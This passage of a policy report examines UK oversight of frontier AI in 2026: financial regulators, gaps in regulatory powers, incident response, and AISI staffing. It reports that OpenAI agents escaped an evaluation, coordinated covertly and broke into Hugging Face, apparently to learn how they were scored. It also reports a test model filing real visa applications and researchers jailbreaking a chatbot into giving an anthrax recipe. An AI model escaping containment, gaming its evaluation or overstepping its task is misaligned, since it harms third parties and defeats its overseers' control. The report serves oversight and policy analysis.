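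On 22 April the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank chairs jointly with the trade body UK Finance, met to discuss Mythos. The group includes financial firms, the authorities and the NCSC, according to teiss' *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others*. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that it concluded the industry was ready. Just over three weeks later, the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA warned firms that frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" in cyber work, faster and more cheaply, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but the later warning is the better guide because a group that includes the industry had an obvious interest in sounding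 calm.

AISI's influence was clearest in July, when the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* drew on AISI's tests, according to UK Finance (2026), and concluded that advances in frontier AI since December 2025 had increased the risk to financial stability. The Bank and the PRA planned to consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risk, partly because such models could leave banks less time to fix a flaw before someone exploits it. In this case the arrangement worked as intended, because AISI measured something that no bank supervisor could have measured, and a body with legal powers over banks began to act on it. But three months after the Mythos result, the consultation had still not begun.

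CAIRF's part is much harder to see. In a seven-page letter, Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that the Bank worked closely with AISI on the risks that frontier AI agents could pose to financial stability. She also mentioned the DRCF, but not CAIRF. The team may reach the Bank through the Treasury, but it is unlikely to be an important partner if she left it out. A regulator can easily use a technical finding about what a model can now do, but the Bank has less need of a general list of risks because its own staff scan for them.

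The Bank of England can see some AI risks more clearly than the central units can. Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, reports that the Bank drew attention to $450 billion of AI-related debt. If investors lost faith in AI companies, lenders could suffer badly even if every model worked perfectly, and no test at AISI would reveal that risk.

### What financial regulators cannot reach

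Banks increasingly buy AI instead of building it. The Bank of England's 2026 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, those that matter most to a firm (reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A supervisor can ask a bank how it chose its supplier and what it would do if the service failed, but the bank may not know much about how the supplier trained the model.

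Parliament gave the financial authorities some powers over suppliers in 2023. The Treasury can designate a supplier a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then demand information from the supplier, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* notes that this was the first time the regulators had overseen these companies directly.

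The Treasury had thus met the cloud part of the committee's demand months early. The AI part is still unmet, because no company that mainly develops AI models was on the list. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* states that oversight covers only a provider's systemic services to finance. Regulators can ask how quickly Microsoft would restore a bank's systems after a failure, but the regime gives them no general power to ask whether a model is safe to release.

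The authorities' advice on defence has a similar limit, because the large British banks may lack the models they need to follow it. In May the authorities told firms to consider AI defences that could work as fast as AI-driven attacks, according to the FCA. In July Harriet Rees, the Starling Bank executive whom the government had appointed to advise on AI in banking, said that the large British banks still had no firm date for access to Mythos. The few institutions that had it were mostly British branches of American banks. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported this in *英国银行拿不到顶级AI安全模型 政府顾问紧急敲响警钟* (2026), along with Anthropic's reply that it was gradually opening the model to organisations outside the US. The Bank of England also set up a forum in July for the most important banks and market operators to share what they had learned about using frontier AI for defence. The forum cannot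 supply models that its members are unable to buy, and it adds no new regulatory expectations, according to the Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)*.

### One model, several regulators

The problem is worse outside finance, where most regulators have no equivalent of the critical third parties regime. Suppose a developer in California updates a general-purpose model, and the new version handles unfamiliar foreign names badly. In Britain, a bank uses the model to check loan applications, a medical device company has built it into a tool that sorts hospital referrals, and a recruiter uses it to shortlist candidates.

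| Use of the model | Main regulator | What the regulator can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking loan applications | FCA | Make the bank put its lending decisions right | The model itself |
| Sorting hospital referrals | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Make the manufacturer remove an unsafe device from the market | The developer, unless it also makes the device |
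| Shortlisting job candidates | Information Commissioner's Office | Act against the recruiter for using personal data unfairly | The developer, unless it has broken data protection law itself |

Even if each regulator did its job well, the flaw in the model would remain. The bank, the device company and the recruiter would each have to work around it, and other customers would keep using the model without knowing about the flaw. CAIRF might notice that the complaints had the same cause, but it could only report this.

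In 2024, DSIT gave the example of an invented accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which had built the tool on a foreign company's biased model. If a rejected candidate complained of discrimination, the law would usually hold the accountancy firm responsible because it is the last company in the chain, even though it is the least able to fix the model. This is unfair to the firm and may put others off using AI.

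Some British regulators do have powers over AI developers. DSIT pointed out that data protection, competition and consumer law can all apply to companies that develop AI, and the medicines regulator has powers over anyone who manufactures a medical device. But each of these laws deals with a particular kind of wrong. A developer that trains a model to be very good at finding flaws in software, the kind of capability that alarmed the Bank, has probably not broken any of them.

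The gap is wider before an AI system is released. Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block a release if they found a serious risk. He could name only the legal conditions on automated decision-making, and said that regulators mostly check compliance afterwards. He relied on AISI's early access to make up for this, but AISI cannot block a release either.

### Ways to close the gap

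Ministers could start by giving regulators a legal duty to have regard to the five principles. Camrose expected in 2023 that regulators as well as companies would eventually face binding requirements. A duty would push the slower regulators to take AI seriously, and MPs could hold them to it. DSIT objected that a duty would reduce flexibility, but this seems overstated, because regulators could still decide what the principles meant in their own fields. A better objection is that a duty would not give regulators new skills or powers. A regulator that has no authority over an AI developer today would still have none, and would also have to report on the new duty.

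Rules for developers would deal with the problem directly, and DSIT itself made the case for them in 2024. Under these rules, a few companies developing the most capable general-purpose models would be accountable for making them safe enough, and sector regulators would keep control of how people use the models. DSIT argued that voluntary promises would become harder to rely on as more companies built such models and competed to release them, and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good.

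It nevertheless held back, because it feared that acting before anyone understood the risks could lock in the wrong measures. Camrose had said that the evidence needed for a law on frontier AI did not exist anywhere in the world. That was fair in 2023, but AISI has since spent three years gathering such evidence. The case for leaving AISI's legal position unchanged has also weakened. Narayan saw no reason to change it in February 2026, since AISI's access to unreleased models was unmatched, but seven months later a request from the White House interrupted that access. The remaining argument for waiting is the Business Secretary's worry that no country could pass such a law alone. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). That is a good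 argument for international rules, but the worry is weaker for models already on sale in Britain. A law could make their developers report serious flaws to the regulators of the firms that use them.

A more ambitious proposal is to create a dedicated AI regulator. It would give developers, sector regulators and the public a single body to contact, and it could act once on a flaw that several regulators would otherwise have to address. Camrose objected that new bodies take time to set up and can overlap confusingly with existing ones. Narayan doubts that AI needs separate treatment. He compared it to statistics, a general method that companies use for many purposes, and said that a firm's legal responsibilities are the same whichever method it uses. Onwurah answered that the technology might not be radically new but its impacts were.

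Both ministers' objections are persuasive against a regulator for every use of AI, which would have to learn medicine, lending and recruitment from scratch. They are much weaker against a small regulator that dealt only with the developers of the most capable models and left the uses to others. Narayan's comparison also does not hold for those models, because unlike a regression formula, they have to be tested in a sealed environment in case they attack someone. The practical difficulty is staffing, since such a regulator would need the same experts as AISI. If it took over AISI, companies might become more guarded with the people they now help voluntarily.

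In finance, the government could take a smaller step without a new law. The Treasury can designate more suppliers as critical third parties if they meet the legal test, and Breeden confirmed that an AI provider could be one of them. Rees has also recommended that ministers consider bringing important AI suppliers into financial regulation. Designation would let the Bank question a developer about outages and recovery plans, and make rules about them. It would do little about a model that works as intended and helps a criminal attack a bank that has never bought it. It would also do little for a hospital that depended on the same developer, because the regime protects only finance. The clause that ministers added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would take a similar approach to other essential services.

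## Preparing for a serious AI incident

Ministers can learn from tests and registers that a dangerous event is likely and still be unready for it. When AI agents start doing harm, someone has to notice and tell a body that can help. A department has to take the lead, and somebody needs the legal power and technical means to stop the agents. Officials need practice working together under pressure. Afterwards, investigators have to find out what went wrong, even if luck prevented any damage. The UK has most of these arrangements for ordinary cyber attacks. It announced its first steps for incidents involving AI agents only in October 2026, three months after the best-known case.

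### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating the cyber skills of its agents, some of them got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, the evaluation group METR published a *Brief independent investigation* of their behaviour. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

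OpenAI learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face, so the response depended on the victim noticing it. Other victims have been slower to notice. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who pointed out that an OpenAI agent's activity in Australia's Medicare portal took months to come to light.

Public authorities played only a small part in what followed. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but state officials said this incident did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The investigations that took place were voluntary and limited. GovAI says they produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.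 In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### A similar escape in Britain

Suppose AI agents escape while a developer in London is testing them, and break into a British cloud company that stores software for other firms. The cloud service keeps running, and there is no sign that the agents took personal data.

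The cloud company has no clear duty to report the incident. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require larger cloud providers to notify the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours of an incident that substantially affects their service, but this incident has not. Data protection law sets the same deadline for a breach of personal data that puts people at risk, which would apply if the agents had copied customers' records. The company can choose whether to call the NCSC, and probably would because it would want expert help.

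The developer has even more freedom, because no British law on AI obliges it to tell AISI, CAIRF or a minister that its agents have escaped. Employees who thought their company was hiding an escape would take a risk by speaking out, because whistleblowers have too little protection, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

AISI disclosed the similar incident in its own cyber evaluation, but a private developer with a product launch ahead might be less open. That incident also creates a problem for planners, because AISI would be the government's main technical adviser in an agent incident, and if the incident began there, somebody else would have to investigate.

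| Body | How it would hear of the escape | What it could order |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own monitoring, or a call from the victim | An immediate stop to its agents |
| NCSC | A voluntary report | Nothing; it advises and helps |
| AISI | A voluntary report | Nothing; it could analyse the agents' behaviour |
| Information Commissioner's Office | A legal duty, but only if the service or personal data suffered | Better security, with fines for failures |
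| Police and National Crime Agency | A report of a suspected crime | Arrests, and seizure of equipment under a warrant |
| High Court | An application from the victim | An injunction against the developer |
| Ministers | A briefing from the NCSC or AISI | Nothing specific to AI; emergency regulations if the threat were grave enough |

The police would be unsure whether anyone had committed an offence, because the basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 depends on what a person knew and intended, and nobody told these agents to break in. A court can act within hours, but the victim first has to work out whose agents they are.

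In practice, only the developer could stop the agents quickly, and only if it wants to and knows where they are running. It may refuse if it thinks officials are overreacting, and it may be unable to if the agents have copied themselves to other people's machines.

### COBR and the choice of a lead

In a serious emergency the government convenes COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where it meets. The prime minister or another senior minister usually chairs it, and the relevant departments, agencies and experts attend. COBR has no legal powers of its own, so it relies on the existing powers of those attending to carry out its decisions. It could send NCSC staff to a hospital within the hour, but it could order a company to shut down a model only if a minister attending had the power to do so.

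The usual way of choosing a lead department, by the effects of the emergency, works badly for an escape like the one in London. The best time to stop escaped agents is before they have harmed anyone, when there are no effects to go by. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the written statement that set out the October measures, Narayan (2026) named the NCSC, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and AISI as partners in planning for agent incidents, but did not say which department would lead the response.

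It would be simplest to name the Cabinet Office in advance as the lead for the first day of any incident involving AI agents. It could hand over to another department once the effects were clear. A ministerial meeting is too slow for the first decisions, so the NCSC's duty officer should already have the phone number of someone at each major developer who can switch agents off at any hour, and permission to call without asking a minister.

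### Emergency powers and the "kill switch"

Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers called in September 2026 for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, including an "AI kill switch". Ministers already have broad emergency powers under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but can use them only under strict conditions.

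The Act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare can include deaths and disruption to health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. When an emergency is happening or about to happen, the government can make temporary regulations if the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, but they must be proportionate. They lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days. Ministers did not use these powers even for Covid-19, when they relied on public health law and a new Act.

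Agents that were shutting down water companies would clearly meet this test. Ministers could then order a British data centre to disconnect the computers the agents were using, or forbid essential services from using a particular model. The agents in the London example would probably not meet the test, because they pose no serious threat to anyone's welfare yet. The Act therefore gives ministers very strong powers, but only late in an incident.

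Parliament could fill the gap with a narrower power that lets a minister order a data centre or AI provider in the UK to suspend specified agents for, say, 48 hours. A judge would review the order afterwards. The threshold for using this power could be lower than in the 2004 Act because the order would do much less.

Even a well-drafted kill switch would often fail, because it would not stop copies of an open-weight model running on thousands of private machines, and a British minister could not easily enforce an order against a data centre in Texas. Switching off a model would also disrupt any hospitals and banks using it for ordinary work, so officials would need to know who depended on it before they gave the order. The departmental logs that CAIRF hopes to collect would help identify users in the public sector, but there is nothing similar for private companies. Kelly argues in the article's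 title that Britain must also rely less on foreign technology. A British alternative would make it less disruptive to switch off an American model, but the UK has no comparable model.

### The measures of 12 October 2026

In a speech on 12 October, Narayan warned that a major cyber attack on the UK like the breach in Australia was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The measures he announced that day ranged from programmes already running to ideas that ministers had only agreed to explore.

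Cyber defence was the furthest advanced. In two pilots, officials had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code belonging to 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension. Muncaster reports that Narayan also said in his speech that a central monitoring service had cut the time departments took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. This is a large improvement, but AI agents could still exploit a weakness within eight days.

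AISI had also resumed testing new models before release, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan attributed this to talks with developers and the US government, including a gathering of AI companies that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

The response plan for agent incidents was at a much earlier stage, and Narayan described the work as "first steps". He wanted the government to be able to establish quickly what had gone wrong, contain the danger and support the people affected. Ministers were also considering how organisations should identify and report near misses, and whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should do more about loss of control.

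The last measure was AI verification, which means checking a developer's claims about how it built, tested or runs a system. Narayan wanted to explore whether British expertise in computer hardware could help. In an incident, verification could let officials check a company's claim that it had shut down its agents. The methods are still new, and the Cabinet Office promised details of its support "in the coming months".

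| Measure | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AISI tests of new models before release | Under way, with developers' consent |
| Use of frontier AI to find flaws in government systems | Under way and expanding |
| Response plan for incidents involving AI agents | In development |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law at the end of November |
| Clause on AI cyber incidents | Tabled on 19 October; details left to later regulations |
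| Near-miss reporting | Under consideration |
| AI verification | To be explored |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December |

### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change

The Bill would update the 2018 regulations. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025, according to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), before most of the agent incidents. As introduced, it would require regulated companies to notify their regulator and the NCSC of a significant incident within 24 hours, and to send both a fuller report within 72 hours. The duty would also cover incidents that were likely to cause serious disruption but had not yet done so. The Bill would also let ministers direct a regulated company to act when national security was at risk.

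According to the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the rules would cover data centres as essential services, as well as companies based abroad that provided the relevant services in the UK. In the London example, the cloud company would then be more likely to have to report, and ministers might be able to direct the data centre where the agents were running. But the developer would still have no duty to report unless it was regulated for some other reason, for instance as a critical supplier.

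A week after Narayan's announcement, the government tabled its clause on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. Regulations and an industry consultation are to follow. This sounds much milder than the worldwide inspection power Smith objects to, but both accounts can be right, because ministers often take broad powers for a modest purpose. The consultation will give companies a say in the detail, but it is a weaker safeguard for Parliament, which can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them.

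If passed, the Bill would take effect in phases, and 12 regulators apply the regime, according to *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*, a briefing from the aerospace and defence trade body ADS Group. An agent incident that reached hospitals, power companies and data centres could therefore produce reports to several regulators on the same day. Sending copies to the NCSC would let one body see the pattern across them. The Bill as introduced made no similar provision for AISI, so the NCSC would have to pass on anything that suggested a model was misbehaving.

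### Deciding what to report

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called the lack of AI incident reporting a "concerning gap" in the government's plans when DSIT was still in charge of them. It said news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in AI systems since 2014, and that authorities in aviation and medicine routinely collect and investigate such failures. Most of the 10,000 incidents were probably minor, but the total leaves out any that companies kept quiet, which are the main reason to require reports.

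A law that covered only harmful incidents would miss some of the most useful evidence. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised, but a more capable agent that acted the same way on a more sensitive website could cause serious damage. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and disclosed it in October.

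A duty to report every oddity would overwhelm officials with trivial cases, so the definition of a near miss matters. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), designed for the United States, offers one solution. Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the system did not endanger the country. It would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that case. For example, if a company had claimed that its agents could not leave their test environment, it would have to report even a single harmless escape, but not an agent's rude answer to a customer.

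The definition is good because it ties reporting to what the company has promised and would not need rewriting each time the technology changed. But a developer could reduce its duties by making vague claims, so someone would have to check the case before accepting it. Requiring the case only before deployment would also be too late for the Hugging Face break-in, which came out of an evaluation inside OpenAI. A British version would need to require it before a company began high-risk tests as well.

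Companies also cannot report incidents they have not noticed. Baker told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would have to come with proper oversight of what agents do while they run. Her company sells security products, so it stands to gain from such a rule, but the Hugging Face and Medicare cases support her point.

Companies will be reluctant to report near misses if each report can become evidence in a lawsuit like California's. In aviation, the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch deals with this by looking for causes so that others can avoid them, and leaving liability to the courts. An AI investigator could work the same way, with the law protecting companies that report near misses promptly and honestly, but not those that hide serious harm. The investigator should be separate from AISI, which depends on developers' goodwill.

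Britain will also need to hear about incidents abroad, since American companies build most of the models it uses. Hoefer reports that in October the White House said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. So the first official warning of an escape from an American laboratory would probably go to Washington. The UK needs an agreement that US officials will pass such warnings on within hours, and the interruption to AISI's access in September is a reason to get this in writing.

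### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The first major test after the October announcement came on 26 November, when attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took online services down as a precaution. By 28 November it had confirmed that the attack was deliberate, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre investigated.

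The Department for Work and Pensions kept paying pensions and benefits after the attack, although people could not make new claims or update their details online. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) reports that jobcentres and telephone lines also stayed open. Universal credit, the main working-age benefit, was back online by 2 December, but the online services for pensions and for personal independence payment, a disability benefit, were still down. This supports the Cabinet Office's practice of planning for consequences whatever their cause, because staff did not need to know what part AI had played to keep making payments.

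To contain an attack, officials need to know how AI was used in it, and the government's account of this was unclear. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, points out that Burnham first told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was confirming it. Downing Street used the weaker wording. Nobody explained whether AI had helped human hackers or agents had carried out the attack themselves, or which agency had made the assessment. If people were using AI as a tool, the NCSC could treat the attack as an unusually fast version of a familiar crime. If agents were acting alone, investigators would also have to find out who was running them, on which model, and whether they were still active elsewhere.

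Martin could not establish how the investigation that Burnham ordered differed from the normal procedure after an attack on government. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have made little difference even if it had been in force, because it does not regulate central government departments. The departments' standards come from the Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026. Ministers admitted when they launched the plan that Whitehall's approach to its own cyber security had failed, and that the government could not meet its target of protecting every government organisation from known vulnerabilities by 2030.

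### Exercises

The UK government has rehearsed for other kinds of catastrophe. In 2016 Exercise Cygnus simulated a severe influenza pandemic, and the official report concluded that the UK's preparations were not sufficient for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. Ministers and officials practised for a pandemic again in autumn 2025, in Exercise Pegasus. There appears to be no public record of a national exercise of similar scale for AI agents that have escaped control.

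The publicly known AI-related exercises are narrower. Muncaster reports that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre held a series of hackathons in which teams used frontier AI to find over 400 flaws in public sector software, which staff then fixed. The Bank of England is adding AI to the cyber exercises it runs for finance. These events improve defences and technical skills, but they do not show whether a minister, an AISI researcher and an engineer at a foreign company could agree within an hour on what to switch off.

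An exercise on that question could be small. In one scenario, an American developer tells AISI on a Friday evening that some of its agents have copied themselves to rented computers in Britain. The company thinks the copies are harmless and wants to watch them over the weekend, but AISI disagrees. Two hospital trusts use the same model to manage appointments. Officials would have to find out who leads, who can make the data centre disconnect the machines, and what the hospitals would do if the developer withdrew the model. The organisers could run the exercise first under current law and then as if the Bill were in force. This would show ministers which missing powers mattered most while they could still change the regulations.

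Each finding would also need a deadline and someone responsible for acting on it. Cygnus revealed serious weaknesses more than three years before Covid-19 reached Britain, but the Covid-19 Inquiry heard that officials had still not finished acting on its lessons when the pandemic began.

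## Staff, pay and budgets

A central AI risk unit can find only the dangers its staff know how to look for. In May 2026, The Star described how four AISI experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused when they asked directly, but after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions, it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. An official without those skills would have seen only the refusal and might have told ministers that the safeguards worked.

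Experience inside an AI company also helps. The Star reports that researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) receive no information about how companies train and build their leading models, while AISI says it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. In either case, someone who has recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind will know which questions to ask. That knowledge goes out of date quickly, so AISI has to keep hiring.

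### Headcount and budget

The latest official count comes from Narayan, who mentioned "over a hundred" technical experts in October 2026. AISI also employs policy, operations and strategy staff, but its website gave no total in mid-2026, so the technical share is unclear. The Star put the whole workforce at roughly 100, a figure that probably covers only the technical staff.

AISI's budget is £66 million per financial year, according to the same website. It also has more than £15 million for grants, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The Star reports £360 million in government backing. That would be about five and a half years of funding at the current rate, so it must be a total for several years.

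In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or by 36% if spread over five. The same package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre to find cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Both will compete with AISI for some specialists, so public bodies may spend part of the money outbidding each other.

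CAIRF's headcount and budget do not appear to be public, but DSIT has said that the unit's skills range from data science to law. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own risk analysts. Its job advert for an *AI Risk Analysis Lead* describes a Risk Assessment Team that follows emerging AI risks and works closely with DSIT's policy teams. It makes sense for analysts to work beside the people who run the tests, but CAIRF's staff are further from the evidence.

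A warning is also wasted if the officials who receive it do not understand it. Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk manager at AISI, developed training on frontier AI with a colleague there. He says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that demand was high and that the training has reached over 400 civil servants. That is a tiny part of a civil service of roughly half a million. It could be enough if the 400 include the people responsible for AI risks in each department, but attendance figures do not show whether they do.

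### Higher pay and faster hiring

The civil service has a special pay framework for digital and technology specialists, but the AI Security Institute's technical posts are outside it. The institute's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 recruitment notice, lists five pay levels, from £65,000–£75,000 at Level 3 to £145,000 at Level 7. Each salary combines a base with a technical allowance, which at Level 7 nearly doubles the base of £74,605. The allowance lets the government offer more to a machine-learning engineer without raising the base salary of other officials at the same grade.

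AISI pays its 28.97% pension contribution only on base salary, which is a drawback for staff. At Level 7, the contribution is about £21,600 a year, compared with £42,000 if it applied to the whole salary.

AISI still pays well by the standards of public research. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, was advertising an AI security research post at £45,505 to £51,465. AISI's lowest technical band starts about £13,500 above the top of that range, although the jobs may differ in seniority.

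AISI has also piloted "Class Approvals", which Wallich says let it recruit more quickly while keeping the usual standards for interviews and oversight. Judging by the name, officials approve similar posts as a group instead of one at a time. AISI says applicants for technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. It can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas. For other posts, it has dropped the rigid format common in civil service interviews, in which candidates describe a situation, a task, an action and a result.

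These methods have brought in people whom government would normally struggle to attract. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she became AISI's chief technology officer. Adam Beaumont, the interim director until the summer of 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that tests models' safeguards by attacking them, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. AISI attracts such people partly because they can study unreleased models, are free to publish and don't have to sell a product.

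### What still gets in the way

Security clearance is the hardest obstacle to remove. The two lower levels of national security vetting that AISI uses normally require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. AISI can therefore hire a leading researcher from California who cannot discuss classified threats with colleagues. This makes it harder for AISI and the NCSC to work out together what a test result means for the country. An earlier AISI job advert, reposted by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist*, required security clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting, which would have excluded most people who had recently moved to the UK.

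The government cannot simply waive these checks, because AISI handles unreleased models and research on weapons, and a hostile state would be keen to place someone there. But the government could start vetting as soon as a candidate accepts a job, and keep as much technical work as possible unclassified so that new staff can contribute while they wait.

Wallich also criticises rigid promotion rules, which frustrate staff. Civil servants usually have to compete for a vacancy at the next grade to be promoted, whereas an AI company can raise a good engineer's pay at once. Two practices meant to make recruitment fair can also make strong candidates harder to identify. Name-blind recruitment hides candidates' identities to reduce bias, but the best evidence of ability in AI research is often published papers and code that carry their names. Standard interview panels treat everyone alike, but their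 members may be unable to tell an exceptional specialist from a competent one. AISI could still guard against bias by having outside experts mark an anonymous technical test before anyone sees a CV.

Competition from companies is a bigger problem than any of these rules. The Star reports that many AISI staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and that some call their time in government a "tour of duty". The £145,000 ceiling has not changed since the earlier advert, because AISI raised the base salary at that level by £5,835 and cut the allowance by the same amount.

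AISI could afford to pay a few people far more than the ceiling allows. If it had 100 technical staff earning £110,000 on average, a rough guess from the pay bands, their salaries would come to £11 million, or a sixth of its annual budget. But ministers would have to defend paying a researcher more than almost anyone else in government.

People on a tour of duty also leave. In August 2026 AISI appointed Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and long-standing government adviser, as director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Leung gave up her full-time post a month later, and by November AISI's careers page described Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist. New leaders can bring fresh knowledge from industry, but so much change in one year puts at risk the personal contacts that AISI's voluntary access to models depends on.

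### Moving between government and AI companies

AISI needs people from the companies it tests, and some of them own shares in those companies when they join. Ian Hogarth, its chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The Star reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion. Selling removed the conflict of interest, but few people could give up a gain like that, and a strict rule on shares will put off some of the best-qualified candidates.

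Moves in the other direction, from government to AI companies, are harder to manage, as Matt Clifford's case shows. Clifford had advised the Prime Minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs in September 2026, in charge of its dealings with governments outside North America, and planned to keep the ARIA post.

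McDonald (2026), the science minister, later told MPs that officials had known about the job since 31 July. The officials assessed the conflict of interest and agreed safeguards with the department's most senior civil servant in August. Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company was not to gain from anything he learned at ARIA.

These safeguards did not prevent objections after the public announcement on 2 September. Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan that the two roles created "a clear conflict of interest". Her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked what assessment officials had made, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign. Times Higher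 Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. Stan notes that the Guardian described him as forced out under pressure from senior MPs. The day after Clifford's decision, a second group of MPs demanded urgent information from the Business Secretary in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026).

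McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September. He had agreed that Clifford would stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor, but under tighter conditions. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald was confident in these measures, but he also asked officials to consider how to strengthen the department's procedures for conflicts of interest.

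He did not directly answer Onwurah's question about the limits of recusal. Recusal works when the overlap is narrow, such as when a board member owns shares in a single grant applicant. It works poorly for the chair of an agency that funds much AI-related research, because decisions that might affect Anthropic would arise constantly. Clifford would have had to withdraw from much of the job or keep judging for himself when recusal was necessary.

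Critics also objected to the Anthropic job itself. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) argues that British start-ups will now compete against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was supposed to be their champion. Clifford's resignation from ARIA does not resolve this objection, since he keeps his contacts and his knowledge of how ministers think.

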